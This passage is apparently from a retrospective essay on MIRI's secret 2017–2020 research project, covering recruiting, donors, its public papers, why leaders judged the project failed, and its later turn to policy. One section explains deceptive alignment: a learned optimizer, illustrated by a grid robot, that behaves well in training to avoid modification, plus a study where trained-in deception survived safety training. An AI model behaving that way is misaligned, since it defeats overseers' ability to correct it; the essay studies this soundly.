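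Shlegeris did not mention secrecy, but some of these reasons may have been connected with it. An engineer who has to choose their own tasks needs to understand the whole project, and candidates could not learn about a private project in advance. Long trials are also more necessary when an employer cannot first work with candidates in public. MIRI had expected that problem, but Shlegeris did not say it was why the trials had become longer.

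He also described four talented people who had turned down important technical work on risks to humanity's survival. The first had a comfortable, well-paid job and did not want the inconvenience of moving. The second thought AGI was probably far off and preferred a job that suited their skills better. The third was partway through a PhD, and the fourth was unsure about effective altruism's unusual beliefs. None of them cited secrecy. But four anecdotes from one recruiter are weak evidence, and he would rarely have heard from people who lost interest before applying because they couldn't find out what MIRI did.

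### How donors could judge the work

Most donors knew even less than job candidates, who could spend several days talking to the staff. Donors could look at MIRI's track record, decide whether they trusted its leaders, or examine the research it still published, but all of these were weaker guides to the new research directions than to MIRI's earlier work.

MIRI's track record was mainly in Agent Foundations. Logical induction showed that MIRI could find and support someone like Scott Garrabrant, but the new directions came from other people's ideas and relied on engineering that MIRI had little experience managing. Taylor wrote in the comments on her second post that she did not believe the private research was as good as the earlier public research. But she also said that she had learned almost nothing about the secret projects while she worked there, and that disillusionment might have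 led her to overestimate how much MIRI had changed.

People who already knew the staff found it easier to trust them. One supporter wrote in an online discussion that he definitely trusted Soares to be telling the truth about his unpublished solution to the tiling agents problem, and counted the result as the same kind of progress as MIRI's earlier work. But even a sincere researcher may have made a mistake in a proof or solved a problem that turns out not to matter, and outsiders could check neither. In a later discussion, another participant reasonably suggested that people should credit Soares and Yudkowsky with valuable secret insights only as far as their public writing justified it, or as far as they trusted someone who had worked closely with the two, though this standard favours donors with good connections in Berkeley.

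In 2019, MIRI said it did not mean to imply that the work it described was representative of its research as a whole, and in 2020 it said that its public work was generally unrepresentative. Donors could use the published research to judge whether MIRI still employed capable people, but they could learn little from it about the project that most of the new engineers had joined.

A participant in another discussion pointed out that funding groups for their visible results would encourage them to produce whatever typical donors can evaluate, even if other work is more important. This is a fair defence of giving researchers some freedom, but it does not help donors tell a good secret project from a bad one.

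Open Philanthropy had earlier increased its support for MIRI largely because a respected researcher praised logical induction. A private result of similar quality could have persuaded a funder in the same way only if MIRI had shown it to someone the funder trusted.

### What donors did

Soares had predicted that secrecy would make fundraising harder. In November 2019, Shlegeris said the effect was unclear and might not exist, which surprised him because he had expected more people to stop donating. He relayed a comment from his colleague Rob Bensinger that MIRI had suspected in April 2017 that nondisclosure would hurt its fundraising, but then received much more money that year than before. To explain the increase, Bensinger pointed to the rise in cryptocurrency prices and to a new staff member who worked on fundraising.

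Those figures are a poor test of the general policy, because donors in 2017 knew only about the temporary measure. The Long-Term Future Fund money from 2018 is not much better evidence, since MIRI announced the general policy only five weeks before the end of that year.

Shlegeris also gave his answer the month before MIRI's fundraiser fell well short of its goal, which was the first clear sign of trouble. Objections to the private research were one of several possible reasons for the shortfall. The policy probably put off some individual donors, but nobody knows how many or how much they would have given.

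Large funders kept supporting MIRI despite the secrecy. Open Philanthropy gave it about three times as much in 2020 as in 2018. In December 2020, MIRI announced a $563,000 award from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in the same post that reported limited progress on the private research. These funders may have had access to information that the public did not, as MIRI's policy allowed, or they may have supported MIRI for its staff and its other work. Their grants therefore do not show that anyone outside MIRI had examined the private research and found it promising.

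MIRI did not publish a full budget or complete lists of its outputs. A MIRI employee later said this was mainly because the organisation wanted to be free to try a variety of unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, and less because it feared speeding up AI. The employee explained that MIRI saw itself as asking for money only from donors who were willing to trust its staff, and it could work this way as long as there were enough of them.

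## What did MIRI publish in these years, and how does it compare?

Between 2018 and 2020, MIRI's researchers continued to publish while the private project was the organisation's largest focus. Four publications stand out, each by a handful of people at most, and outsiders could read, criticise and use them.

### "Embedded Agency"

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) presented MIRI's older Agent Foundations problems as parts of the larger problem of how an agent can reason and choose well when it is part of the world it is trying to change. They first released the work in 2018 and substantially revised it in August 2020.

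AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, already gave researchers a good theory of agents that stand outside their environment, but they had nothing comparable for embedded agents. Demski and Garrabrant divided the missing theory into four parts:

- Decision theory concerns how to choose when one's own choice is just another fact about the world.
- Embedded world-models concern how to represent a world too large to fit in one's head.
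- Robust delegation concerns how to build a smarter successor that one can trust.
- Subsystem alignment concerns how an agent can keep its own parts from working against it.

The five-and-ten problem shows why even simple decisions are difficult for such an agent. A program can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and its only aim is to get more money. It has access to its own code and searches for a proof that taking the $5 would get it more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

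Consider the statement S: "If the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing." If S had a proof, the program would find it and take the $5. S would then be true, because the program would get $5, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition, such as the one about taking the $10, counts as true. A proof of S would therefore make S true. According to Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement itself. So S has a proof, and a program that searches for long enough will find it and take the $5.

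"Embedded Agency" surveys obstacles but does not offer a theory that overcomes them. Researchers were still working on the problem years later. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to state AIXI's supposed failures precisely, prove that they occur, and assess progress towards a replacement.

### Learned optimizers and inner alignment

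*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defined optimization broadly enough to cover both senses John Maxwell had distinguished in 2018. It also examined what happens when a training process produces a system that pursues an objective of its own.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does not search for anything, although the person who designed it was one. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible parameters for a network. The resulting network usually is not one. An image classifier, for example, can simply apply the rules it has learned. But a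 network could also learn to plan, by predicting the results of several actions and choosing the one with the best predicted result. It would then be a learned optimizer, which the paper calls a "mesa-optimizer".

Developers choose the training objective, which gradient descent uses to score such a network. The network's own search uses a learned objective, which nobody wrote and which may differ from the training objective. Inner alignment is the problem of making the learned objective match the training objective. Outer alignment is the problem of making the training objective match what the developers want.

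Suppose developers train an agent to reach the door in a series of mazes, and all the doors are red. An agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things get the same score. If the developers then put the second agent in a maze with a blue door and some red objects, it will navigate skilfully to a red object instead of the door. This failure is more dangerous than ordinary incompetence because the agent has kept its ability to solve mazes.

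#### When training might produce an optimizer

Hubinger and his co-authors used a simple model to suggest when training would favour learned optimizers. Suppose a system faces N different situations, each of which needs a completely different strategy. The training process has a total amount P of optimization to spend, measured in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. It can spend some of it on tuning the system for each situation in advance. Or it can spend f(x) on making the system able to do x bits of searching for itself, in whatever situation it meets. The total optimization applied to each situation is

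(P − f(x)) / N + x.

For example, suppose 100 bits of optimization are available, and using them all to build a system that searches for solutions itself provides 10 bits in each situation. Tuning the system in advance instead provides 20 bits per situation if there are 5 situations, but only 5 bits if there are 20. Search therefore has a greater advantage in more varied environments. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that the model makes many questionable assumptions, but it gives a reason to expect the problem in general-purpose systems more than in narrow ones. They suggested restricting the tasks on which developers train a system as one possible precaution.

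#### Deceptive alignment

A learned optimizer might also behave well during training only because this serves its own objective later. The paper calls this deceptive alignment and illustrates it with a robot on a small grid. The training objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's learned objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. The robot knows it will do two runs in training and three afterwards. If it goes to B in training, gradient descent changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, its objective stays the same and it can reach B in all three later runs.

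"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that a system could behave well in training just to avoid being modified, but only if three conditions hold. Its objective must extend beyond the next change to its parameters. It must have some understanding that training selects it for a particular objective, and of what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to go away eventually. If all three hold, good behaviour in training is poor evidence of a good objective.

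The argument was theoretical. The co-authors wrote in 2019 that current systems certainly did not produce dangerous learned optimizers, and that nobody knew whether future ones would. They had no general, precise test for whether a network was an optimizer, partly because researchers did not understand well enough how networks work internally. Their definition of an optimizer requires an explicit search, but they were unsure whether a system needs one to pursue a goal coherently. A network could fall outside the definition and still be dangerous for similar reasons.

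#### Who wrote it, and how people have used it

Evan Hubinger was a research intern at MIRI when he worked on *Risks from Learned Optimization*. According to MIRI, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse were external collaborators. Scott Garrabrant was the only co-author on MIRI's permanent research staff. Hubinger's name comes first, but the version serialised online credits the first four authors with equal contributions. MIRI supported the research and hired Hubinger in 2019.

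The paper also benefited from outside criticism. It acknowledges comments from more than a dozen people, including Paul Christiano, whose feedback Buck Shlegeris regretted losing on the private research. Christiano suggested a distinction that is central to the paper's account of deception, between a system that adopts the training objective as its own and one that merely knows what the objective is.

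Other researchers soon adopted the vocabulary. In 2020, Hubinger compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, using inner and outer alignment as two of his four criteria. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) explained the subject to a general audience. *MISR* (2024), a paper on measuring how leading AI models reason about themselves in pursuit of goals, cites the 2019 work. An AI system would need some such ability to work out that training might change it. *MISR* also cites a 2024 study, with Hubinger as first author, in which researchers trained language models to be deceptive and found that the deception persisted through safety training.

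The later research has made part of the 2019 argument testable. However, the researchers deliberately built deception into their models, so their result concerns whether safety training can remove it, not how often ordinary training would produce a deceptive system. The citations show that people found the concepts useful, which is a success for deconfusion, but they don't establish that the feared failure is likely.

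### Two frameworks from 2020

MIRI considered Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism its most interesting public work of 2020. Both address problems from "Embedded Agency".

Cartesian frames are Garrabrant's attempt to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, he represented a situation as a table. Each row is an option for the agent, each column is a way the environment could be, and each cell is the resulting world. Suppose the rows are "umbrella" and "no umbrella" and the columns are "rain" and "sun". The agent controls whether it has an umbrella, because one row guarantees an umbrella and the other rules it out. If the agent can look outside first, the table gains two rows, "umbrella only in rain" and "umbrella only in sun". The agent can then also control whether its umbrella matches the weather.

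Different tables can describe the same world, so the boundary depends on how we choose to look at the situation. Garrabrant hoped to derive inputs, outputs, time and subagents from such tables. One early theorem is that an agent can't observe something it controls. Otherwise it could follow the impossible rule "carry an umbrella if and only if I am not carrying one".

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, summarized the framework at length in his newsletter, and *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presented it to readers interested in decision theory and the theory of knowledge. But the framework assumes that an agent can freely choose among its options, so it leaves open what an option is for a deterministic program, which was the difficulty in the five-and-ten problem.

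Infra-Bayesianism addresses a different weakness in standard theories of learning. A Bayesian reasoner assigns a probability to each hypothesis in a set and adjusts these probabilities as evidence arrives. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, that her framework deals with "non-realizability", which means that the true hypothesis isn't in the set. This must be the case when an agent is smaller than the world it is learning about.

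A betting example in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows how this can go wrong. There are two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Bob, a Bayesian, can bet on whichever one his opponent asks, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. He expects to gain 5 cents on average. But his opponent can predict his answers and always asks a question he will get wrong if there is one. Bob is safe only when he would be right about both, which has a probability of ¼, so his actual average result is

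¼ × $1.10 − ¾ × $1 = −$0.475.

An infra-Bayesian reasoner considers a set of probability distributions, including ones for every way the opponent might choose the question. It judges each action by its worst expected result within the set. Betting has a negative worst case and refusing guarantees zero, so it refuses. The same caution may lead it to turn down good bets from harmless opponents.

Kosoy and Alexander Appel spent five months on the work they published, under the names Diffractor and Vanessa, as *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Kosoy came up with almost all the ideas and theorems, while Appel wrote them up and filled in the proofs. Other people published follow-up work for years, but few could have absorbed the original easily. adamShimi, who wrote an explanation of it, called the posts really dense and hard to understand fully, and in a later note Kosoy and Appel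 advise newcomers to start elsewhere. This difficulty gives some support to Soares's view that outsiders gain little from early ideas, but publishing the work also let other people write easier explanations.

### MIRI's own scores

MIRI also rated its public progress on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). The table gives its scores for three years, with the predictions in brackets.

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2018 |
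|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | 5 (3) | 5 (5) | – |
| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 2 (3) |
| Vingean reflection | 3 (3) | 4 (1) | – |
| Error tolerance | 1 (3) | 1 (3) | – |
| Value specification | 1 (1) | 2 (3) | – |
| Embedded world-models | – | – | 1 (3) |
| Robust delegation | – | – | 1 (2) |
| Subsystem alignment | – | – | 2 (2) |
| Other | – | – | 2 (2) |

The scores can't measure MIRI's total progress, although they seem to show a sharp decline after logical induction. Soares made the predictions for the earlier years, while Garrabrant judged 2018 and may have had different standards. The categories also changed. Logical uncertainty became part of embedded world-models, and Vingean reflection became part of robust delegation. Only decision theory kept the same name throughout, and its score fell by one point.

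MIRI based the earlier scores on the largest technical result in each area, so ten modest results counted the same as one. It also warned that three "limited" scores do not add up to one "modest" score, so the scores can't be averaged. Garrabrant thought one result on embedded world-models deserved a 2, but he counted it towards 2017, when a colleague produced it, rather than 2018, when MIRI wrote it up. The area therefore scored 1 for 2018 instead of 2.

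The 2018 scores also left out more private work than Garrabrant had expected. MIRI made no predictions for 2019 because it was hard to predict what it would disclose. The 2018 misses were not unusually large. Only five of the ten predictions for 2015 and 2016 were exactly right, and the 2016 prediction for Vingean reflection was off by three points.

The scores also poorly predicted which work would matter to other people. The 2 for subsystem alignment largely reflected the forthcoming paper on learned optimizers. A year later, according to MIRI, Garrabrant considered that paper comparable in importance to "Embedded Agency" for explaining the main difficulties in alignment. A scale designed for technical results may undervalue a paper whose main contribution is a set of definitions.

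### Small public projects and the large private one

Judging by the public record, MIRI's small projects did better than its large private one. Two people developed the first version of infra-Bayesianism in five months, and an intern and three outside collaborators did most of the work on a paper that researchers still cite. The private project had far more staff and money, but MIRI's leaders judged in December 2020 that it had largely failed.

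One plausible reason for the difference is that a few people who share an idea can develop it without much coordination, and publishing lets them get help from critics like Christiano. But the comparison favors MIRI's public research, since the four works described here are among the best of it and were selected partly because other people found them useful. MIRI listed dozens of smaller public results from 2018 and described the collection as interesting but not groundbreaking. A fair comparison would set the private project against all of the public work, including forgotten attempts.

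The public and private work also had different aims. "Embedded Agency" and the paper on learned optimizers succeeded by stating problems clearly. MIRI's leaders wanted the private project to provide a workable foundation for building alignable AI, which is much harder. None of the public work achieved that either. Soares reported in 2019 that he was becoming less confused every week. If he and his colleagues had published what they learned, other researchers might have found some of it as useful as the concept of inner alignment.

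The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of team size from the effect of secrecy. MIRI ran many smaller research programmes alongside its main project and said that most of that work was private too. Without the results of those small private projects, which MIRI has not published, readers can't tell whether small teams or open publication made the difference.

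## Why did the leaders conclude that it had failed?

MIRI was very pleased with its private research in 2018 but scaled it back at the end of 2020. It reported on the work once for each year from 2018 to 2020, and its leaders sounded less confident each time.

In its review of 2018, MIRI called progress "steady and significant" and in line with its high expectations. But the work was going significantly slower than MIRI wanted, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software. MIRI was very eager to hire more people to speed up the work.

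In December 2019, MIRI reported that Soares again had a sense of steady progress, but that it had been slower than he expected. He was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusion and strengthening his theoretical frameworks, because he had hoped for more exciting results by then. He still expected them "reasonably soon". MIRI added that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research, and that surprisingly rapid progress sometimes follows.

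No such results followed in 2020. That December, MIRI reported "limited progress", and Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed".

In 2018, MIRI attributed its slow pace to software delays, which more engineers could plausibly have helped with. By 2019, it attributed much of the delay to Soares's own confusion, which new engineers were less likely to resolve, but MIRI still planned to add ten more people. In 2020, Soares decided that the pace was too slow for the time he thought was left before AGI.

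The reports are weak evidence of how the research was going. In 2019, Soares judged progress mainly by whether he felt less confused each week. A researcher can feel less confused while approaching a solution, but also while getting used to a mistaken picture of the problem. The earlier optimism may therefore have been sincere without being a good indication of whether the project would work.

MIRI partly explained what changed in 2020. It said the move away from the research begun in 2017 was the biggest change of course to come out of the experiments in its pandemic quarantine groups. Experimental results may therefore have contributed to the decision, but MIRI did not describe the experiments.

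### What Soares meant by failure

Soares explained that the project had failed in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing their main efforts on it. He did not claim that anyone had proved the idea unworkable or that MIRI had learned nothing from it. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the underlying theory.

MIRI used milder language in its newsletter, saying that it had made less concrete progress than it expected and was scaling the work back to look for approaches more likely to solve the alignment problem.

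The research had grown largely out of two people's ideas, so losing their attention mattered a great deal. Without those two people, the engineers could continue to write software but would have less help judging how important it was.

The admission is credible because it was awkward for MIRI, which a year earlier had asked donors for $1 million and told them it expected to keep growing. But the people who judged the project had also chosen and led it. Even if they were right that it was no longer worth their time, they could be wrong about the reason.

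### Telling the possible causes apart

Soares was unsure whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the domain was inherently difficult, or because the theory was flawed.

Suppose MIRI had built an optimization program that solved a ten-part problem in one second, but each additional part doubled the time. A 40-part problem would take 2³⁰ seconds, or about 34 years. If fixing a mistake in the code removed the doubling, the cause was poor execution. If the code was correct but another team found a method that avoided the doubling, MIRI had been working from the wrong theory. If someone proved that no method could avoid it, the problem was too hard.

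An outsider would need to see the method, the code and the running times to make this diagnosis. MIRI does not appear to have released any of these for the private research. It has also not said at what point the work became stuck.

### Poor execution

The clearest evidence of poor execution would be a second attempt that used the same theory and succeeded. Some staff hoped to make one, and MIRI thought they might save the projects by correcting mistakes in its approach to the research. MIRI does not appear to have announced a success since then, which counts slightly against execution as the main cause. But the staff who continued the work had less help from MIRI's leaders, so they may not have tested the theory much better.

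MIRI reported software delays in 2018, and Shlegeris said in 2019 that it had too few managers and used programming techniques that slowed some engineers down. These practical problems could easily make a project late, but they are also common in projects that eventually succeed, so they do not explain very well why Soares and Yudkowsky lost hope.

MIRI may also have lacked practical experience with AI. One later critic, who had worked on and off in areas close to machine learning since the 1990s, doubted that people at MIRI had systematically acquired a deep, hands-on understanding of AI systems. MIRI had hired engineers partly to run experiments, but outsiders, including this critic, cannot tell how much its staff learned from them.

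A later private project shows how secrecy can make execution worse. Thomas Kwa was on the small team that worked with Soares after the 2017 research ended. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), Kwa said that Shlegeris had recently pointed out many problems with the team's research and its plan for having an impact, and that he would have left earlier if he had heard these criticisms earlier. The main one was that the team's ideas were too similar to other computer scientists' ideas for the team to expect many easy discoveries.

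Part of that project concerned programs that reason with symbols. The team had written its own SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true, and had read a few papers on the subject. Kwa thought the team could have learned more from the modern research that grew out of old-fashioned symbolic AI. He had the impression that most such efforts had failed, but he still did not have a good idea why.

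The earlier private project had different staff and may have had better contact with existing research. But it was mostly hidden from critics, so its researchers could have made the same mistake for longer.

### A domain that was too hard

If the problem itself was the obstacle, other capable teams using different theories should also have failed. No one has publicly demonstrated a general replacement for gradient descent that is as broadly useful and also easy to align. This is consistent with the problem being very hard, but far fewer people have tried to solve it than have worked on improving neural networks.

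Readers of *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, disagreed about whether such research could work. One thought that intelligence was probably too complicated for theories as simple as those in physics, so any elegant theory would have to make wildly unrealistic assumptions. That reader thought studying human intelligence might be more useful.

Someone replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton, or about life before Darwin. The most powerful theories are surprising because almost nobody imagined that so much could follow from so little. Until someone finds such a theory, a subject that is messy by nature looks much the same as one that people don't yet understand. Another participant added that only MIRI and a few academics had come close to looking for such a theory of intelligence.

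These examples give a good reason to keep looking, but they all come from fields where the search succeeded, and the person who offered them acknowledged that it has not succeeded in some others. Logical induction shows that MIRI could sometimes find a simple condition with many consequences. It also shows that such a theory can be far from usable software, and the private project was supposed to be usable eventually.

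### A flawed theory

The people who knew the theory best had not given up on it completely in 2020. That is some evidence for the theory, especially since they were willing to say that the project had failed. But they had spent years on these ideas, and people are usually slow to give up ideas they have worked on for that long. Soares himself still listed flaws in the theory among the possible causes of the failure.

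Three years without an exciting result are moderate evidence against the theory. Suppose, for illustration, that a project with a sound theory has a 30 per cent chance of producing such a result each year, while a project with a flawed theory has a 5 per cent chance. The probabilities of three empty years are

0.70³ ≈ 0.34 for the sound theory, and

0.95³ ≈ 0.86 for the flawed one.

The disappointing outcome is about 2.5 times as likely if the theory is flawed as if it is sound, so someone who started out undecided would now give the theory about a 29 per cent chance of being sound. Both figures depend on invented numbers. MIRI warned that years can pass between results, which implies that a sound theory is less likely to produce one in a given year than assumed here. Three years without a result would then be even weaker evidence that the theory is flawed.

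A specific counterexample would be far more informative. Yudkowsky has linked to some papers on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets its developers correct it or shut it down, and called them failures. Other researchers can read those papers and decide for themselves what went wrong, but they cannot do this for the private project. A critic complained in *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* that, in some areas of research, nobody really knows what MIRI has tried, or the details of why it succeeded or failed.

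### Running out of time

Soares also gave a reason that applies even if the theory was sound. He wrote that alignment researchers were working to a deadline, because someone might build AGI before they knew how to align it. If a project was moving too slowly, MIRI would be better off abandoning it for one with a real chance of affecting the first AGI systems.

Suppose the theory has a 30 per cent chance of being sound, and that if it is, MIRI has a 10 per cent chance of finishing in time. Its overall chance of success is

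0.30 × 0.10 = 3 per cent.

Even if MIRI became certain that the theory was right, its chance would rise only to 10 per cent. Soares could therefore have some hope in the theory and still think the project deserved much less of his time.

The 2020 announcement does not give Soares's estimate of when AGI would arrive or how long the project would need. In 2017, MIRI's staff collectively thought there was a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist by 2035. If Soares still believed that in 2020, he probably thought the work needed well over a decade. If he had come to expect AGI much sooner, he might have thought the research would take too long even at the pace MIRI had originally planned.

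The argument also depends on MIRI's alternatives. A new project would start with no results and less time, so it would need to be much faster or more likely to work. MIRI had no such project when it made the announcement. Its leaders said they were regrouping and looking for plans that might still have a chance.

Stopping could still make sense, because Soares and Yudkowsky could not search properly for a better idea while spending most of their time on the old one. But when someone asked Yudkowsky in late 2021 how he would reassign alignment researchers if he could, he first answered that he didn't know. In 2022, a MIRI employee wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares still had no new direction that seemed promising enough to become their own focus or MIRI's.

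The employee said that, as far as he understood, the two leaders thought MIRI's research was producing results too slowly for humanity's survival to depend on it, though they did not think all of it had been fruitless. He warned that neither of them had checked his description.

### Competition from deep learning

Outsiders might suspect, more simply, that neural networks were improving too quickly for a replacement to catch up. Companies were already investing heavily in hardware, software and expertise for gradient descent. A small team with a new method would have had to start without most of these advantages.

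MIRI had partly anticipated this objection, since Nate Soares had not required the new foundations to match machine learning in speed or efficiency. A slow system that its developers understood might be good enough for the few tasks that MIRI had in mind for the first AGI.

However, the system would have to be ready before someone else built a dangerous one. Suppose MIRI's method needed 1,000 times as much computing power as deep learning for the same task, and the computing power available to a project doubled every year. A project that used MIRI's method would be about ten years behind, because ten doublings is a 1,024-fold increase. Yudkowsky had wanted a responsible project to have a lead of a year or two. At that rate of doubling, such a lead could make up for a method that needed only two to four times as much computing power, and doing so would leave no time for extra safety work.

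MIRI could reply that developers who chose opaque systems would need several years to make them safe, so a slower but more understandable system might be ready first. This argument holds only if those developers wait until their systems are safe. If they do not, MIRI's method has to be reasonably competitive, whether or not that was its original aim.

MIRI's aim may also have been less modest than it seemed. In the discussion of *What just happened*, Wei Dai recalled hearing from Jessica Taylor, at some point after 2016, that MIRI wanted recruits for a determined effort to reach AGI. If so, MIRI would have needed a more capable system than its public account suggested. But this is a secondhand recollection, and Taylor had learned very little about the secret projects while she worked at MIRI.

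Critics raised the same issue in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), arguing that Yudkowsky had underestimated neural networks for years. One of them later withdrew part of the criticism because it was based on unreliable memory. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that Yudkowsky had some mistaken intuitions about which methods would work, but that these did not affect his main argument. In Sabien's view, Yudkowsky expected any sufficiently powerful AI to be very hard to make safe, however people built it.

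Sabien made one exception, which was that a particular design might make reliable alignment possible. The private project depended on that possibility, so a wrong guess about deep learning could badly damage a plan to replace gradient descent without weakening Yudkowsky's case for worrying about AI.

Soares did not mention competition from deep learning as a separate cause in 2020. It may have influenced him indirectly, since faster progress in neural networks would bring the deadline for an alternative closer. Without measurements of MIRI's method, it is impossible to say how far behind deep learning it was, or whether it ever worked well enough for the comparison to matter.

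### What happened to the staff and the research

When the project shrank, some of MIRI's research staff took jobs elsewhere because MIRI was moving away from work that particularly suited them. Others stayed, some to try to rescue the 2017 research and some to start different experiments. MIRI did not say how many people were in each group.

Shlegeris was at Redwood Research by mid-2021 and is now its chief executive, according to its staff profile, *Buck Shlegeris*. He has worked there on empirical alignment, which involves experiments on AI systems. Edward Kmett wrote while later working at Groq that he wanted to make hardware already speeding up AI more useful for the kinds of systems he thought people could reason about.

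MIRI continued its Agent Foundations research. Some readers of the December announcement thought MIRI was giving up on it, but a MIRI employee replied that the cuts applied only to the research begun in 2017.

For its future work, MIRI considered housing a more varied set of projects whose researchers shared ideas, committing to one new approach after a period of exploration, or reusing theories from the private work in a different form. It did not expect its next approach to resemble those popular elsewhere, because its leaders were still pessimistic about most of them.

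Some people found this frustrating. One critic thought that MIRI's leaders had pursued the questions that interested them most, then dismissed everyone else's work when their own stopped making progress. The critic wanted them to try to align neural networks. MIRI's pessimism about other approaches was consistent, since the failure of one approach does not make the others any better. But its leaders had misjudged how quickly their own project would advance, which gave other researchers a reason to trust their judgement of the alternatives less.

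By 2022, MIRI was looking for very different people. The same employee who described the leaders' views that year said that MIRI's highest priority was finding researchers who could produce promising new ideas. It also wanted executives who could run large alignment projects mostly on their own. Yudkowsky had a handful of ideas that seemed worth pursuing, but MIRI needed people who could understand why each was promising and develop it without him constantly correcting them. The employee advised others who wanted to work on alignment to consider Redwood Research, which needed engineers much more than MIRI did.

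MIRI (2025) described technical research as its main focus until about 2022, so it did not become a policy organisation as soon as the private project ended.

### Later judgements

MIRI has mostly repeated its original verdict. MIRI (2024) quoted Soares's 2020 statement when it looked back on what it called the research push it began in 2017.

Sabien, speaking for himself, was more positive about the decision to try. He wrote that the "research push of 2020/2021" had been "absolutely the right bet" but had resulted in essentially nothing. He described it as an ambitious project with many people and a speculative idea that could have been amazing. He seems to mean the research begun in 2017, but MIRI was already scaling back that work in December 2020, so he may have remembered the dates imprecisely or meant a later effort.

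He also concluded that MIRI's projects in general had a chance only if someone with a clear and ambitious vision took charge, and that small, clear projects worked out more often than large or vague ones. Sabien thought that MIRI's staff were fairly accurate when they estimated a project's chance of success. Outsiders cannot check this for the private research, because MIRI never published such an estimate. Soares predicted in 2019 that exciting results would come reasonably soon, and he was wrong, but one vague forecast is weak evidence of how accurate the staff's estimates were.

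In the discussion of *What just happened*, one participant argued that MIRI's broader plan had at least "failed gracefully". MIRI had started by trying to understand agents, instead of spending a lot of money and computing power on systems it did not understand. If it succeeded, it would know much more about what to do next, and if it failed, it would not have made AI more dangerous. Another participant also thought that MIRI's research had not made the world's situation significantly worse.

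This is a reasonable defence of MIRI's caution, and as far as anyone can tell, it fits the private project well. But the project took several years of skilled people's time and was MIRI's largest focus while MIRI's annual spending rose above $7 million. A failed experiment can still help others by showing them which approaches to avoid. MIRI's staff could use what they had learned in their next jobs, but researchers who had never worked there still had no technical account of what had gone wrong.

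## How did MIRI move from research to policy?

When MIRI's leaders scaled back the research they had begun in 2017, they had no plan to replace it. They spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In 2023 they decided to try to persuade governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI by international agreement. MIRI had previously placed much less hope in this approach than in research.

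### Looking for a plan, 2021–2022

MIRI continued to support Agent Foundations and what remained of the 2017 research on a smaller scale. It did not try to expand the Agent Foundations team, which stayed the same size. MIRI also explored other research ideas and helped set up a shared office for safety organisations such as Redwood Research. Its spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, to $5.4 million in 2022, according to MIRI (2025).

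The staff also wrote a great deal about why they thought the situation was so bad. In late 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that he could see no way out "through hard work alone". On 1 April 2022, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", and opened by saying that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) called the announcement ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but MIRI's staff were writing similar things in earnest.

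MIRI later summarised these writings as arguing that people understood far less about aligning smarter-than-human systems than the task would probably require. In its view, most researchers were working on topics unrelated to the main difficulties, or in ways that assumed the difficulties away. MIRI counted itself among those who had made little progress. It still thought it would be a mistake to give up or to rely on a series of optimistic assumptions. Any breakthrough, it argued, would probably come from an unexpected direction, and people with an accurate picture of the problem would be better placed to use it.

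This gave the staff a reason to keep looking but little idea of where. The writing was of more lasting use because it gave them practice explaining their views to outsiders, which had been a secondary priority during the private research.

### The decision of 2023

MIRI announced Malo Bourgon's appointment as chief executive in October 2023, and he explained the new strategy in January 2024. The first objective was to make it more likely that major governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until people understood such systems much better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. The second objective was to explain MIRI's view of the situation to a broad audience, mainly to support the first. The third was research, which now included policy as well as alignment. Bourgon expected policy and communications to take priority over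 research.

In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the long computations that produce the most capable AI models. MIRI wanted a halt of this kind but recognised that governments might not be willing to go that far. Its fallback was an "off switch", the laws and technical means governments would need to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to.

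A halt only postpones the problem unless someone uses the time well. MIRI said a halt could give alignment researchers the years they lacked. But Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of ability. They wanted people to find ways to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by copying human minds into computers, and hoped the smarter people who resulted could then work out alignment. Hope for ordinary research varied within MIRI, but this view helps explain why its two most prominent researchers were willing to give research a lower priority.

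The change was gradual. On 29 November 2023, Bourgon (2023) still told a group of US senators in *Written statement* that MIRI studied "the technical challenges involved in making smarter-than-human AI systems safe". In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI described its objective as convincing major powers to shut down worldwide development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the time.

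### The reasons MIRI gave

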